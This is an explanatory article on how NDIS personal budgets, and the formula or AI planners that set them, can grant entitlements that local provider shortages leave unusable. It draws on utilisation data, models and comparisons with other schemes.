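# AI planners and entitlements that cannot be supplied: evidence from personal budgets in social care

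## What is a personal budget, and how can it be funded but unusable?

A personal budget is public money that a government grants to one person to spend on support from providers they choose. Governments use these budgets mostly in social care, meaning help with washing, dressing and getting about, as well as therapy and equipment. Australia runs one of the largest such schemes, the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), for people with significant and permanent disability. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which administers it, reported in its *Quarterly Report Q4 2025–26* (2026) that the scheme had 782,013 participants with approved plans at 30 June 2026 and cost $51.2 billion over the previous year.

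A "planner" here is the official, formula or AI system that decides how large each person's budget should be. The person's entitlement is the amount the planner formally grants, in money or in hours. Delivered support is what the person actually receives, which can be much less. Someone with a budget for ten hours of help a week may get two hours, or none, because no nearby provider has a worker available, the rules tie the money to a service that nobody offers, or the person never reaches a service that does exist.

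### One person's path through the scheme

*Creating your plan* (2026), the NDIA's public guideline on planning, uses the example of Sal, an invented participant who has just joined the scheme. The agency commits to starting Sal's plan within 21 days. Its staff collect evidence about Sal's goals, living situation and existing help from family and friends, along with reports from doctors and therapists and perhaps a standard assessment of everyday functioning. Naming a goal does not entitle Sal to funding, because the agency funds only supports that meet its legal criteria, including that they are "reasonable and necessary" and relate directly to the disability. The agency then meets Sal to discuss the draft, and it aims to approve every plan within 56 days.

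The total is the sum of the individual supports. For each one, the agency works out how many hours or items the person needs, how often, and whether they share the support with anyone, then uses a schedule of maximum prices to help convert those quantities into dollars. (The NDIA's *Quarterly Report Q1 2026–27* (2026) records that the responsible minister has held the power to set prices since August 2026, and confirms that a new way of planning will begin in April 2027.) Sal then has to convert the dollars back into hours by buying support from local providers. Sal's five-year plan holds $160,000 for everyday support, which the agency releases at $8,000 every three months, and $1,500 for a shower chair.

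From 1 October 2026, a ministerial decision cuts funding in new plans for social, economic and community participation by 50% and for "improved daily living skills" by 10%, with exemptions for certain supports. The NDIA illustrates this with another invented participant, Andie, whom it assesses as needing $32,000 of daily living skills support. Of that, $11,800 is exempt. The 10% cut takes $2,020 from the other $20,200, which leaves Andie $29,980 to spend. Andie's plan will show both totals. The $29,980 is the entitlement, since Andie can spend no more than that, while the $32,000 is closer to a measure of assessed need. Unmet need is assessed need minus delivered support, so Andie is certain to have some even before looking for a provider, unless they pay the difference themselves.

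A plan can contain up to four kinds of budget:

- Core budgets pay for everyday activities and for taking part in the community.
- Capacity building budgets pay for therapy and training that should reduce the need for support later on.
- Capital budgets pay for expensive equipment, home and vehicle modifications and specialist housing.
- Recurring budgets reach the person's bank account as regular payments.

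Core money is usually flexible, so the person can move it between everyday supports. Capacity building and capital money is "stated", which means the person may spend it only on the supports that the plan describes. A participant who cannot find a therapist therefore cannot spend the therapy money on extra help at home. The agency is moving from some of these groupings to separate "funding components", but it will keep the distinction between flexible and stated money.

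The participant then has to find a worker, because the plan doesn't book one. A local area coordinator, whose job includes connecting participants with services, may help. Some plans also pay for a support coordinator to do this more intensively, but fewer than half do, according to the NDIS Review's *NDIS markets are not delivering on responsive and innovative service delivery*, part of an independent review commissioned by the Australian government. One carer told the reviewers that finding providers was "a full-time job for someone who is supposed to have a disability".

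Once support has been delivered, Sal can pay for it and keep the records personally, have a registered plan manager do so, or leave it to the agency. This choice affects whom Sal can hire. Agency-managed money can go only to providers registered with the scheme's regulator, whereas people who manage their own money or use a plan manager can hire almost anyone for most supports. Self-managers can also agree a price above or below the official schedule. In a town with one registered provider and a long waiting list, that freedom may determine whether someone gets any help.

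In the first three months, Sal spends $5,000 of the $8,000 for everyday support. The other $3,000 rolls over, so Sal has $11,000 for the next three months. Money unspent when the plan ends does not carry over to the next plan. Sal's utilisation rate, which is payments made divided by the budget granted over the same period, is 5,000/8,000, or 62.5%. The NDIA's *NDIS Quarterly Report* (2026) uses the term "committed supports" for the denominator, the cost of what a plan approves. The guideline gives no reason for the leftover $3,000, and the payment record would be the same whether Sal needed less support that quarter or phoned around and found nobody to provide it.

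### From funding services to funding people

Before the NDIS, Australia's governments decided which disability services existed and how much to spend on each. The NDIS Review notes that people with disability could see very little of those decisions and had very little control over them. Governments usually used block funding, in which they pay an organisation to run a service, such as a day centre with a certain number of places, and people fit into the places available. The argument for change was largely that services should suit the individual. The Review repeats a story from the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, about a young woman with Down's syndrome. A special bus used to collect her for activities that might or might not interest her. Once she had a budget, she learned to take public transport, go to the cinema and buy her favourite meal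 at McDonald's. Governments also hoped that providers who had to win customers would find out what those customers valued and compete to supply it. The Review accepts that this is roughly what happened for many participants.

Block funding, however, paid for capacity. Someone given a place in a day centre had a service to attend, even if it was dull, and shortages tended to appear as queues for services that the government itself funded. A personal budget funds a person's demand for support and relies on providers to meet it.

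Whether supply does follow is the central problem in the theory of quasi-markets. In a quasi-market, government pays and sets the rules while providers compete for users. In *Quasi-Markets and Social Policy* (1993), a study of Britain's reforms to schools, health care and social care, the economists Julian Le Grand and Will Bartlett set out the conditions under which this should succeed. There must be enough providers to give users a real alternative, and new providers must be able to enter and failing ones to leave. Buyers and sellers need good information about cost and quality. The expense of searching, contracting and coping with uncertainty must not exceed the gains from competition. Providers must be motivated at least partly by money, and buyers by the user's welfare. Providers should also have no incentive for "cream-skimming", or taking the clients who are cheap to serve and avoiding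 the rest.

The design of the NDIS puts pressure on nearly all of these. On information, the NDIS Review reports that participants struggle to learn what they may buy, what it should cost and what good support looks like, and that the agency lacks the data to see gaps in the market as they open. Searching, as Sal must, is a transaction cost that falls on people who are often short of time and energy. Price caps mostly ignore how complex a person's needs are, so providers have a reason to prefer easier clients who bring in the same rate. Participants also have no incentive to save money, and some told the reviewers they feared a smaller budget next time if they left any unspent.

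But the condition about market structure matters most here, because good information about providers is of little use where there are none. In *National Disability Markets*, Carey, Malbon and colleagues (2018) argue that meaningful choice under the NDIS depends on whether several competing providers exist locally. They also stress that the scheme is a complex set of markets for different supports, spread over a very large country, which can hide gaps. For example, someone in the Kimberley may be unable to find a speech therapist even if Melbourne has plenty of physiotherapists.

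A thin market is one with too few providers or users for competition to supply a service reliably. The NDIS Review adds that numbers may be too small to support any provision at all. For example, three people in a remote town may each have a generous budget for occupational therapy but together not provide enough work to keep a therapist there. At 31 March 2026, 11,876 participants lived in remote or very remote areas (NDIA, *NDIS Quarterly Report Supplement E*, 2026), about 1.5% of the total, so national averages barely reflect what happens to them. Carey and colleagues point out that people with less common needs can also end up with poor services or none, so thin markets can occur in cities too.

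### Delivered support as the smallest of three numbers

A single formula captures how a budget can be real and unusable at once. Take one person, one type of support and one period, and let x be the hours of support delivered. Then

x = min(b, d, s)

where b is the hours the budget buys, d is the hours the person seeks, and s is the hours that providers can offer that person. Delivered support equals the smallest of the three, and whichever is smallest is the binding limit. Suppose, as a round figure for illustration, that an hour of help costs $80. Sal's $8,000 then buys 100 hours a quarter, and any of the three terms could bind:

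- **Budget:** b = 100, d = 130, s = 150, so x = 100.
- **Demand:** b = 100, d = 60, s = 150, so x = 60.
- **Supply:** b = 100, d = 100, s = 25, so x = 25.

More money helps Sal only if the budget is what limits Sal's hours. If the limit is how many hours Sal seeks, the right response depends on why Sal seeks 60. Nothing is wrong if Sal wants only 60, but if Sal could not make sense of the plan, advice would help more than money. If the limit is the supply of workers, neither money nor advice will add an hour until a provider finds another worker or a worker agrees to travel.

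The utilisation rates in these cases are 100%, 60% and 25%, but they are a poor guide to whether people are getting the support they want. The person with the 100% rate wants 30 more hours than they can afford. We cannot tell from the two lower rates whether the cause is low demand or short supply.

The formula describes a single point in time, but its terms can affect each other as they change. People who fail to find a provider may stop looking, which makes a low s look like a low d. Larger budgets may also attract providers and raise s, and the case for a quasi-market depends on the expectation that they will.

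Stated money can be spent only on the support it is assigned to, so the formula also has to be applied to each support separately before the results are added up. Say a plan funds 60 hours of help at home and 40 hours of therapy, and the person wants all of it. Local providers can offer 100 hours of help at home and no therapy. Budget, demand and supply each total 100 hours, so a planner looking only at totals would expect the person to get 100 hours, when they would actually get 60. If the therapy money were flexible and the person had a use for more help at home, they could buy the other 40 hours of it, assuming both supports have the same hourly price.

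A natural way to score the planner is to compare what it grants with people's assessed needs and count the difference as error. This is an allocation objective, meaning a goal scored on what is granted. If Sal is assessed as needing 100 hours and the planner grants 100, the error is zero, even if providers can offer only 25 hours and Sal goes without the other 75. Doubling the budget to 200 hours would leave x at 25 and halve the utilisation rate to 12.5%, because once b exceeds either d or s, increasing it delivers no more hours.

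The people who design a disability scheme presumably want participants to get help, and grant money as a means to that. A specification gap is a difference between what a planner is told to optimise and what its designers want. A more skilled planner would not close the gap here. An AI system that predicted need better than any official would set b more exactly, but in a town with 25 hours to offer, Sal would still get 25 hours. A planner scored on b can therefore score perfectly without increasing x.

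## How much funded support goes unused, and why?

In the 2024–25 financial year, the NDIS granted participants $60.7 billion of support and paid for $46.0 billion of it, according to NDIA figures at March 2026. Participants left about 24% of their funding, more than $14 billion, unspent. Annual payments have grown more than five-hundredfold from $86 million in the scheme's first year, but the utilisation rate, the share of funded support that participants use, has stayed between 64% and 78% in every full year.

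Those totals pool all participants' budgets. *Understanding underutilisation in the NDIS*, a March 2026 briefing paper from the e61 Institute, an Australian research organisation, looks at individuals instead. It uses almost 6,000 plans that ended between January and September 2025, all from the records of one plan manager, Kismet. The average participant used about 58% of their budget, and 34% used less than half, according to Wilson's *One-in-three NDIS plans mostly untouched, report finds*. The official utilisation rate at the time was 74%.

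### Why 74% and 58% can both be right

The NDIA divides total payments by total budgets, so someone with a $480,000 budget counts sixteen times as much as someone with a $30,000 budget. The e61 figure averages individual rates, so each person counts equally.

Imagine ten participants. One has $480,000 and spends 90% of it, while the other nine have $30,000 each and spend half. Together they spend $567,000 out of $750,000, which is 76%. But the average of their ten individual rates is 54%. In general, if b is a person's budget and u is the share of it they spend, then

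rate over dollars − rate over people = cov(b, u) / mean(b)

where cov(b, u) is the covariance of the two, which is positive when people with larger budgets also tend to spend a larger share. In the example the covariance is $16,200 and the mean budget is $75,000, which gives the difference of 21.6 points.

The share of funded dollars that gets spent helps a treasury forecast costs, but it is a bad guide to how a typical participant is doing. It would also be a bad target for a planner, who could raise it fastest by focusing on the few people with very large plans.

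Wilson attributes much of the official 74% to supported independent living (SIL), which is help or supervision with daily tasks in a participant's home. In the NDIA's March 2026 tables, people in SIL were about 5% of participants and held 27% of the budget. They spent 91% of their funding, while everyone else spent 70%. Excluding people in SIL lowers the overall rate from 76% to 70%, which accounts for only about a third of the gap between 74% and 58%.

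Some of the rest comes from the same pattern among people outside SIL. Those whom the agency rates at the highest level of function had an average budget of $22,700 and spent 62% of it, while those at the lowest level had $439,700 and spent 91%. People whose main disability is a hearing impairment spent 51% of an average $19,000. (All these ratios compare a year's payments with budgets at the end of that year, and budgets were growing, so they run a little low.)

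The agency's own medians give a similar result. In June 2026 the NDIA put the average payment over the year at $67,500 and the average budget at $85,400, a ratio of 79%. The median payment was $19,300 and the median budget $32,300, a ratio of 60%. The two medians need not belong to the same person, so 60% is not strictly a typical participant's rate, but it is close to e61's 58% and covers the whole scheme. This is somewhat reassuring because the Kismet sample amounts to only about 1% of the 539,528 participants who used a plan manager in the June quarter, and it excludes people who manage all their own money or leave all of it to the agency.

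### Which supports go unused

The NDIA's March 2026 tables also break spending down by type of support. The percentages below are payments over the year to 31 March 2026 divided by annual budgets at that date.

| Type of budget | Participants not in SIL | Participants in SIL | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 78% | 93% | 83% |
| Capacity building | 57% | 73% | 58% |
| Therapy and similar (part of capacity building) | 57% | 69% | 57% |
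| Capital | 47% | 73% | 54% |
| All budgets | 70% | 91% | 76% |

In 2022 the Melbourne Disability Institute's *Using an NDIS plan* reported the same ordering, with utilisation rates of 81% for core, 59% for capacity building and 56% for capital. It also reported that 32% of participants used less than half their funding, close to e61's 34%, although the two figures come from different data and years.

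Spending rates are lowest in the budgets that hold stated money, and the e61 economists think its rigidity is one reason it goes unused. The e61 Institute's *NDIS participants spending less than half their funding* reports that participants use flexibility where they have it, and that a substantial share of the inflexible budgets, particularly the small ones, is almost entirely unspent. Theo Gibbons, one of the economists, points out that a person can have unused money and unmet needs at the same time.

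Transport illustrates what flexibility does. Participants outside SIL had $461 million in their plans for transport and spent $824 million, or 179% of the budget, presumably by moving money from other core supports. Their transport budgets had been set too low by nearly half, and participants were able to correct the mistake themselves, which nobody can do with a therapy budget.

But rigidity cannot be the whole explanation, because people spend some stated budgets readily. Participants outside SIL spent 84% of their stated budget for plan management fees but 32% of their employment budget, which is restricted in the same way. People in SIL used 69% of their therapy money, compared with 57% for everyone else under the same rule. A likely difference is the effort needed to spend the money. A plan manager sends its own bill, and a person in SIL has staff who can ring a clinic, but somebody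 living alone has to find an employment service and persuade it to take them. Rigid categories make these obstacles matter more, because money that can't be spent in one category can't be moved to another.

The table also doesn't show how much of the unspent therapy money is due to a shortage of therapists, because therapy is both stated and, in many places, scarce.

### Remote areas, and the 2% that lies between regions

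The best evidence of missing providers comes from remote Australia. The NDIS Review found that over one in three established participants in remote areas were getting no help with daily activities, and over one in four were getting no therapy. In East Arnhem, in the Northern Territory, the Melbourne Disability Institute puts utilisation at 47%, against 75% for the whole scheme. The NDIA's *The NDIS market* (2019) treats a region as a possible thin market if its utilisation is more than ten percentage points below the national benchmark.

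Yet the e61 Institute's economists found that geography matters little overall. Participants in outer regional areas spent only about 6% less of their budgets than those in major cities. About 2% of the variation in the share of budget spent is between regions, and the rest is between people who live in the same region. Pelin Akyol, e61's research manager, concludes that participant-level factors and plan design are the most important reasons for underspending. Wilson goes further, writing that the study suggests access to services "cannot be blamed".

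This is the best available argument against a pure supply story, but it proves less than it seems to. A share of variance depends on how many people have a problem as well as on how bad the problem is, and very few participants live in remote places. Suppose a fraction p of participants live there and use δ percentage points less of their budgets, on average, than everyone else. The variance that this creates between the two groups is

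p(1 − p)δ²

About 1.5% of people live in remote areas, and their utilisation rate is 20 points lower, so remoteness contributes a variance of 0.015 × 0.985 × 400, or 5.9. If individual rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, a reasonable guess when a third of people use less than half their funding, the total variance is 900 and remoteness explains 0.7% of it. Using the 28-point gap in East Arnhem raises this to 1.3%. The gap would have to be about 35 points for remoteness alone to explain 2%.

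So a market could fail badly across all of remote Australia and barely change e61's statistic. A representative sample of 6,000 participants would include only about 90 from remote areas.

A shortage that affects every region equally would not create any variation between regions. Suppose that in every region half the participants mainly need therapy, cannot get enough of it and use 40% of their budgets, while the other half need other kinds of help and use 80%. Every region then averages 60%, so none of the variation lies between regions, even though a lack of therapists explains the entire difference between the two groups. The 98% includes the effects of anything that can differ between neighbours. That covers how well they understand their plans, but also whether they need a scarce support and whether local providers will take them on.

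The 2% suggests that differences between regions in the number of providers do not cause most of the country's underspending. If they did, regional averages would differ much more. A government that sent extra providers only to the regions with the lowest rates would leave most of the money unspent, though it might greatly help the people who live there.

### Housing, where the agency counts both sides

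For most supports, nobody publishes how much providers could offer. Specialist disability accommodation (SDA), purpose-built or adapted homes for people with very high needs, is an exception. The NDIA publishes the numbers of eligible people and enrolled homes in each region. At 31 March 2026, 25,633 participants were using SDA or were eligible for it, and 9,370 of them (37%) were not using it.

The share not using SDA varied widely by location. It was 25% in Victoria, 57% in Western Australia and 75% in Tasmania. In outback Queensland, 20 people were eligible but none was using SDA. The region had no enrolled homes, and the agency listed none under construction there.

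A simple count of places would suggest that such cases are rare. The homes enrolled across Australia could hold at least 30,271 residents, which is more than the whole number of eligible people. In the south-east of Perth, enrolled homes had room for 654 residents and only 490 people were eligible, yet 249 of those people were not using SDA. (The agency estimates who is using it from payments, bookings and addresses, so these numbers are approximate.)

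The NDIA gives several reasons why an eligible person might not be in SDA. The funding may be new to their plan, or they may not be ready to leave their present home. They may also be waiting for a vacancy or for builders to finish, or have not found a suitable home in the right place. Someone who isn't ready to move has low demand for now, but someone who needs a wheelchair-accessible home near their family faces a shortage if the empty room is an hour away and has the wrong design, even in a city with spare rooms. Over the two years to June 2026, the number of enrolled homes grew by 22% a year, but the number of eligible people not yet using one fell by only 5% a year.

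A planner that measured supply as the total number of places in a city would therefore detect no shortage in Perth, and could go on granting housing money to people who cannot find a home that suits them.

### Learning to use a plan

The e61 economists also found that people use more of their plans the longer they have been in the scheme, which Akyol describes as a learning curve. The NDIA reported the same pattern in 2019, when participants on their fifth plan used 78%, more than those on their first. Supply is therefore probably not the only limit. A person who has learned which providers answer the phone, or what a line in the plan allows, can get more out of the same local market.

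Waiting lists, as well as learning, could produce such a curve. Someone who joins a waiting list in their first year may reach the top of it in their second, and their spending will rise even if they have learned nothing. Growing budgets may also explain part of the curve, since people with larger budgets tend to use a larger share. The NDIA reports that participants who joined in 2017–18 had an average budget of $61,300 in their first year, and that those still in the scheme in their ninth year had an average of $139,000. People who struggled most may also have left the scheme. A planner can also raise the share used by resetting budgets to past spending, but this is unlikely to explain the overall trend because budgets grew. To separate learning from queueing, researchers would need to know when each person first asked for a service and when it began.

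Interviews are better suited than payment records to explaining why support goes unused. The University of Adelaide's *Understanding Drivers of NDIS Plan Utilisation* (2021) describes interviews with 161 participants and family members or carers at five sites across Australia, and consultations with others involved in the scheme. The Department of Social Services, which commissioned the work, wanted to know about four groups at risk of low utilisation: people from Indigenous or culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, people with complex needs, people with a psychosocial disability (one that arises from a mental health condition), and people in regional or remote places. Only the last group is defined by where people live, so the government evidently thought distance was not the only cause of underspending.

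Participants in areas with more socio-economic disadvantage use less of their budgets, so equal budgets can still produce unequal support. The finding does not establish why. Providers may prefer to open in wealthier suburbs, or residents of poorer ones may have less time, transport and help with paperwork. If the second explanation is mainly right, a planner that gave everyone the same accurate budget would most benefit the people who need the least assistance to spend it.

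### What the Melbourne projects add

Researchers at the University of Melbourne tried to compare groups more carefully in two projects, one on Victoria and one on Australia as a whole. The Victorian health department commissioned the first, and the Melbourne Disability Institute's *The NDIS in Victoria* (2021) is its full statistical report. Disney, Devine and colleagues summarise the project's results in *NDIS Utilisation Project* (2021). They examine plan size and spending separately, and how each varies with geography and previous use of disability services. A companion summary of the qualitative work, also titled *NDIS Utilisation Project* (2021), describes what helped or hindered 109 participants with a wide range of disabilities in using their plans.

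The Melbourne Disability Institute's national study, *NDIS Plan Utilisation*, used a special extract of agency data covering plans and payments from July 2016 to June 2020, along with details such as age and disability. It included only completed plans from after the scheme's trial period. The study focused on First Nations participants, culturally and linguistically diverse participants, and people in low socio-economic areas, and adjusted for other factors that affect plan size and spending. Without that adjustment, a group with many young children might seem to underspend because of its culture or income when the real reason was age. The study also aimed to assess whether a set of hypothetical interventions could close the gaps, which bears on what a planner can change.

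Some groups in the study received larger plans than comparable participants but spent similar amounts, which shows why the researchers were right to keep plan size and spending separate. For example, if one group has an average budget of $40,000, another has $50,000, and both spend an average of $28,000, their utilisation rates are 70% and 56%. Anyone who saw only the rates would conclude that the second group was getting less support, when both get the same amount in dollars.

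Whether the second group is worse off depends on why its plans are larger. If planners gave it more because its members need more, the unspent $22,000 probably reflects a good deal of unmet need, but it may reflect very little if planners overestimated what members need. The utilisation rate is the same in both cases, so a planner that treated the 56% as evidence of over-granting could cut support from the people who had the most difficulty obtaining it.

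### How much unspent money is harmless?

Some funded support is bound to go unused. The *NDIS Plan Utilisation Project*, a description of the national study, acknowledges that full utilisation is unrealistic. Akyol makes a related point about buffers, the money a plan includes in case a person needs more help than usual. Someone whose condition fluctuates should have enough for a bad month, and will have money left over after a good one.

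A simple model illustrates how much unused support buffers could explain. Suppose a person's need over a year is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 100 hours, and the planner grants 100 hours so that they never run short. If providers can always supply what the person asks for, they will use 75 hours on average. Across many such people the utilisation rate is 75%, almost exactly the official figure, and nobody has any unmet need. But a third of people in the e61 sample use less than half their budget, which nobody in this model does.

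Buffers alone could produce that third only if planners granted a large share of participants more than twice what they turn out to need. Some plans may be that generous, but buffers seem unlikely to be the main explanation. Core budgets, which pay for the most predictable daily help, also go partly unspent, and the smallest and most restrictive budgets are the ones that people hardly touch. Akyol likewise accepts some underspending as normal, but thinks that this much among a third of participants may mean that people are struggling to reach services or that plans do not fit their needs.

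Other people no longer need a support in their plan. A relative may have taken over the cooking, or a piece of equipment may have lasted longer than expected. Their money is unspent because d, the amount they seek, has fallen, so finding them a provider would not help.

So a sensible target for utilisation is well below 100%, but nobody has established what it should be. *Comparative analysis of budget utilisation in individualised funding models* examines similar schemes in Australia and abroad, partly to find out whether any of them used a benchmark and what an appropriate level might be. The right level probably varies by person and support. A therapy plan for a child with steady needs should leave little unspent, whereas a plan for someone with an episodic illness might rightly leave a great deal.

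### Why payments cannot identify the cause

All of these explanations face the difficulty illustrated by Sal's unspent $3,000. When delivered support x is less than the budget b, payments do not show whether demand d or supply s was the limit. Either demand alone or supply alone could explain all the underspending in the agency's database. Collecting more records or training a more powerful AI system on them does not help, because each new record fits both explanations equally well.

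Facts about the participants help explain unused support only when combined with assumptions. A low rate of use in a remote region suggests a supply problem if we assume that people there want as much support as people elsewhere. A rising rate over time suggests that participants are learning to use their budgets if we assume that providers' capacity stayed the same. These are fair assumptions, but they come from outside the payment data. A planner that estimated "demand" from past purchases would instead assume that people who bought less wanted less. It would record a person who had searched for a year without success as somebody who did not want the service.

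A smaller complication is that providers often send invoices late. The NDIA's *Utilisation of plan budgets* explains that the agency therefore counts six months of payments ending three months before the reporting date. The utilisation rate for the financial year 2025–26 was 71% in March 2026, but the NDIA expected it to rise as more invoices arrived.

When a policy change cuts budgets, people can use a larger share of their funding while receiving less support. The NDIA's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) explains that the cuts to community participation and daily living skills will reach people as the agency creates or reassesses their plans, and as plans renew from February 2027. Participants outside SIL had been spending 87% of their core budget for social and community participation. If a person spending at that rate had their budget halved, they could spend at most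 50% of the original budget. Their utilisation rate could rise to 100% while their support fell by more than two-fifths.

A change in prices is more informative because it alters what providers are willing to offer without altering what people need. In another paper, the e61 Institute studied the effects of the agency's July 2025 adjustments to the scheme's price caps. The results suggest that the adjustments affected the amount of service as well as spending, which the economists describe as a trade-off. If providers always had spare capacity and participants were buying all they wanted, a modest change in the caps should alter spending but leave the amount of service about the same. The finding is therefore some evidence that supply limits what people receive, in ordinary markets as well as remote ones.

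Housing vouchers in the US face a similar problem. A voucher pays part of a household's rent, provided that the household finds a landlord who will accept it before a deadline. In 2019 about six in ten households that received a new voucher managed to lease a home with it. The rest got nothing, whereas people with an NDIS plan can use part of it. Families often wait years for a voucher, so lack of demand is unlikely to be the reason so many go unused. But an expired voucher does not show whether the household found no affordable homes, met landlords who refused vouchers, or had nobody to help it search.

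Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for care at home, and states authorise much of it in hours. If an agency has no aide to send, those hours go undelivered even though the person is entitled to them. A 2024 federal rule required states to report the percentage of authorised hours that people receive for several kinds of home care. This percentage measures delivered support more closely than a ratio of dollars would, because price changes cannot distort it. However, it does not distinguish between visits missed because no aide came and visits the family cancelled.

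A record of participants' attempts to get services would distinguish someone who bought 60 of their 100 hours and had three requests turned down from someone who wanted only 60. It would show when a participant asked for a service, which providers refused and why, how long the wait was, and whether the person gave up. The NDIA does not yet have such a record even for specialist housing, the support on which it publishes the most detail. It says that future improvements to its computer system should help it understand why people may not be using that funding.

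## Do the systems that set entitlements take account of supply?

Nobody keeps a full record of failed searches for support, but some facts about supply are easy to obtain. For example, an official can find out by phone whether a town has a speech therapist. The systems that set people's budgets mostly have no way to use this information. Of the five compared here, several adjust for local differences in the cost of care, but none includes the number of hours that local providers can offer.

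| System | Main input | Output | Room for human change | Where local supply enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIS new framework planning, from April 2027 | Structured interview and questionnaire | Dollar budget for up to five years | Staff can order a new assessment but cannot choose a different total | Remoteness loading, unpaid family care, some housing rules |
| Support at Home, Australia | Standard aged care assessment | One of eight funding levels | Review on request; no override by assessors at launch | Not in the funding level |
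| Arkansas Medicaid, 2016–2018 | Nurse's standard assessment | Weekly hours of care | Almost none | Nowhere |
| Idaho Medicaid, formula rejected in 2016 | Inventory of needs | Annual dollar budget | Appeals and exceptions | Indirectly, through past spending |
| English resource allocation systems | Needs questionnaire | Provisional budget | Council sets the final figure after planning | Local costs, and a check that care is obtainable |

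### How the NDIS will calculate a budget

New framework planning will replace the process that Sal went through, in which the agency adds up individual supports. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's consultation paper, *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), says that adults will start moving to it in April 2027 and that the transition should finish by December 2030. The government had planned to begin in mid-2026. It says the delay allows for more testing and consultation, but Barrett, in *AI in the NDIS*, cites a March press report that senior technology staff at the agency had warned in internal documents that the July start was at critical risk. The department's *Documents related to National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026) puts the cost of preparing for the change at $270.1 million in 2026–27.

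The process starts with a support needs assessment, in which a trained NDIA employee interviews the participant. The core of the interview is adapted from version 6 of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), which the Centre for Disability Studies developed and Australian disability services have used for about 20 years. It covers 12 areas of life, including mobility, self-care, communication and mental health, and records how often the person needs support and how much. A second questionnaire covers personal circumstances, such as living arrangements, work and help from family. Some people also need one or more of 23 targeted assessments, for example of epilepsy, wheelchairs or home modifications, which often draw on a health professional's report. The paper describes no question about whether a suitable provider has room for the person.

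The agency then sorts the person's needs into 18 categories of support and calculates the money for each. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning*, a fact sheet on budgets, describes five methods:

- For help at home, the agency estimates the hours needed and multiplies them by an hourly price.
- For therapy and support coordination, it places the person at a relative level of need and converts that level into money.
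- For home modifications and expensive equipment, it uses a quote or a benchmark price.
- For specialist housing and behaviour support, the amount depends mainly on policy decisions and the official price schedule.
- For a few supports, such as specialised driving lessons, everyone eligible gets a single amount.

Neither document gives the weights, scores or conversion tables. In August the department said it would publish the details of the calculations later in 2026, after more testing, along with drafts of the rules. So outsiders can tell which kinds of information the method uses, but cannot reproduce a budget from a completed assessment.

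All but two of the 18 categories, plan management and private vehicle transport, include an adjustment for remoteness. Help at home also has a deduction for informal support (unpaid help from family and friends). The deduction depends on how often they help and how durable the arrangement is. Suppose Sal needs ten hours of help a week at $80 an hour, and a sister can reliably provide three of them. If the agency deducted all three, Sal's annual budget would fall from $41,600 to $29,120.

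The method therefore takes account of one kind of supply, the care that relatives provide. An available relative reduces the budget, because the planner assumes that the relative's hours will be delivered. But the planner also treats the seven hours that Sal has to buy as available wherever Sal lives, without checking that they are.

Housing is a partial exception. A participant can get money for medium-term accommodation while their long-term home is unavailable or unsuitable, so a housing shortage can lead to a different kind of support. Quotes also give a little information about supply, since a builder who quotes for a ramp presumably intends to build it. The published outline has nothing comparable for everyday help and therapy, which most participants rely on.

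### More money for remote areas is different from more hours

A price loading is extra money for places where care costs more, whereas a supply constraint is a limit on the hours of care available to buy. The two are easy to confuse because both vary with geography, so a planner that applies a price loading for remoteness may seem to have dealt with shortages in remote areas.

Let B be a budget in dollars and p the ordinary price of an hour, so that the budget buys b = B/p hours. If the price in a remote town is higher by a fraction λ, a loading that raises the budget by the same fraction gives

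b = (1 + λ)B / ((1 + λ)p) = B/p

The loading lets the budget buy as many hours as it would at ordinary prices. A supply constraint would instead add the condition x ≤ s, where x is the hours delivered and s is the hours that providers can offer the person. Raising the budget B does not relax that condition unless the extra money attracts more providers.

Daar's *Remote NDIS pricing 2026–27*, a commercial guide, gives the maximum price for an hour of speech pathology in a remote area as $271.59, 40% above the ordinary limit of $193.99. For a child in a city who needs 40 hours a year, this therapy costs about $7,760. The same money buys only 28.6 hours at the remote price, so the agency would have to grant a remote child about $10,864 for the same 40 hours.

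Now suppose that the only speech pathologist who visits the town can offer the child ten hours a year. The loading adds $3,104 to the plan, but the child gets ten hours with or without it. The family spends $2,716 either way, so the utilisation rate is 35% without the loading and 25% with it. The loading does correct a real unfairness in what the money could buy, and it would make a large difference if the pathologist had 40 hours free.

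The loading might help indirectly if the family can buy support elsewhere. The price limit depends on where the provider delivers the support, so a family willing to drive to a city clinic would pay the lower city price and could afford 56 hours, before travel costs. Video appointments also extend supply, although Daar notes that they carry the same loading as in-person ones. The family has to find these alternatives itself, because the calculation does not identify any.

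### Can a person change the computed budget?

A human planner who knew that a town had no therapist could respond, for example by funding a different support, but only if the planner had the power to change the budget.

*NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut under sweeping overhaul* (Lyons, Guardian Australia, December 2025) describes an internal briefing at which an agency director told NDIA staff that the computed budget was "not a recommendation". The delegate, the official who approves a plan, could influence the amount only by accepting the assessment that produced it or asking for a replacement. Staff currently use computer tools to draft plans, but they can amend the drafts. The agency told the Guardian that the new system is not automated, because trained assessors conduct the assessments. The NDIA's online update *a new way of planning* adds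 that trained staff will always approve plans.

Both accounts can be true, since someone can have the power to approve a figure but not to change it. The legislation supports the director's description. Under section 32K of the scheme's founding law, the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), the total amounts "must be worked out" by applying the method in the rules to the needs assessment report. Section 32L requires the agency to arrange a replacement assessment if the decision-maker is satisfied that there should be one.

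That text dates from November 2025, and Parliament passed a large set of amendments on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). The amendments do not seem to have changed this point. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes those on new framework planning as minor, and the consultation paper published the day the bill passed still cites section 32K as the basis of the budget method. The amendments also permit automated decision-making in the scheme, with protections, so the law now allows more automation than it did when the Guardian report appeared.

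As things stand, a trained official will approve every plan but cannot raise a computed $40,000 to $45,000 just because the lower figure looks inadequate. The official can check that the assessment is complete, reject a faulty one, and decide matters such as who manages the money and how long each funding period lasts. The consultation paper also proposes giving eligible people a default amount for community supports, which would no longer depend on a delegate's judgement.

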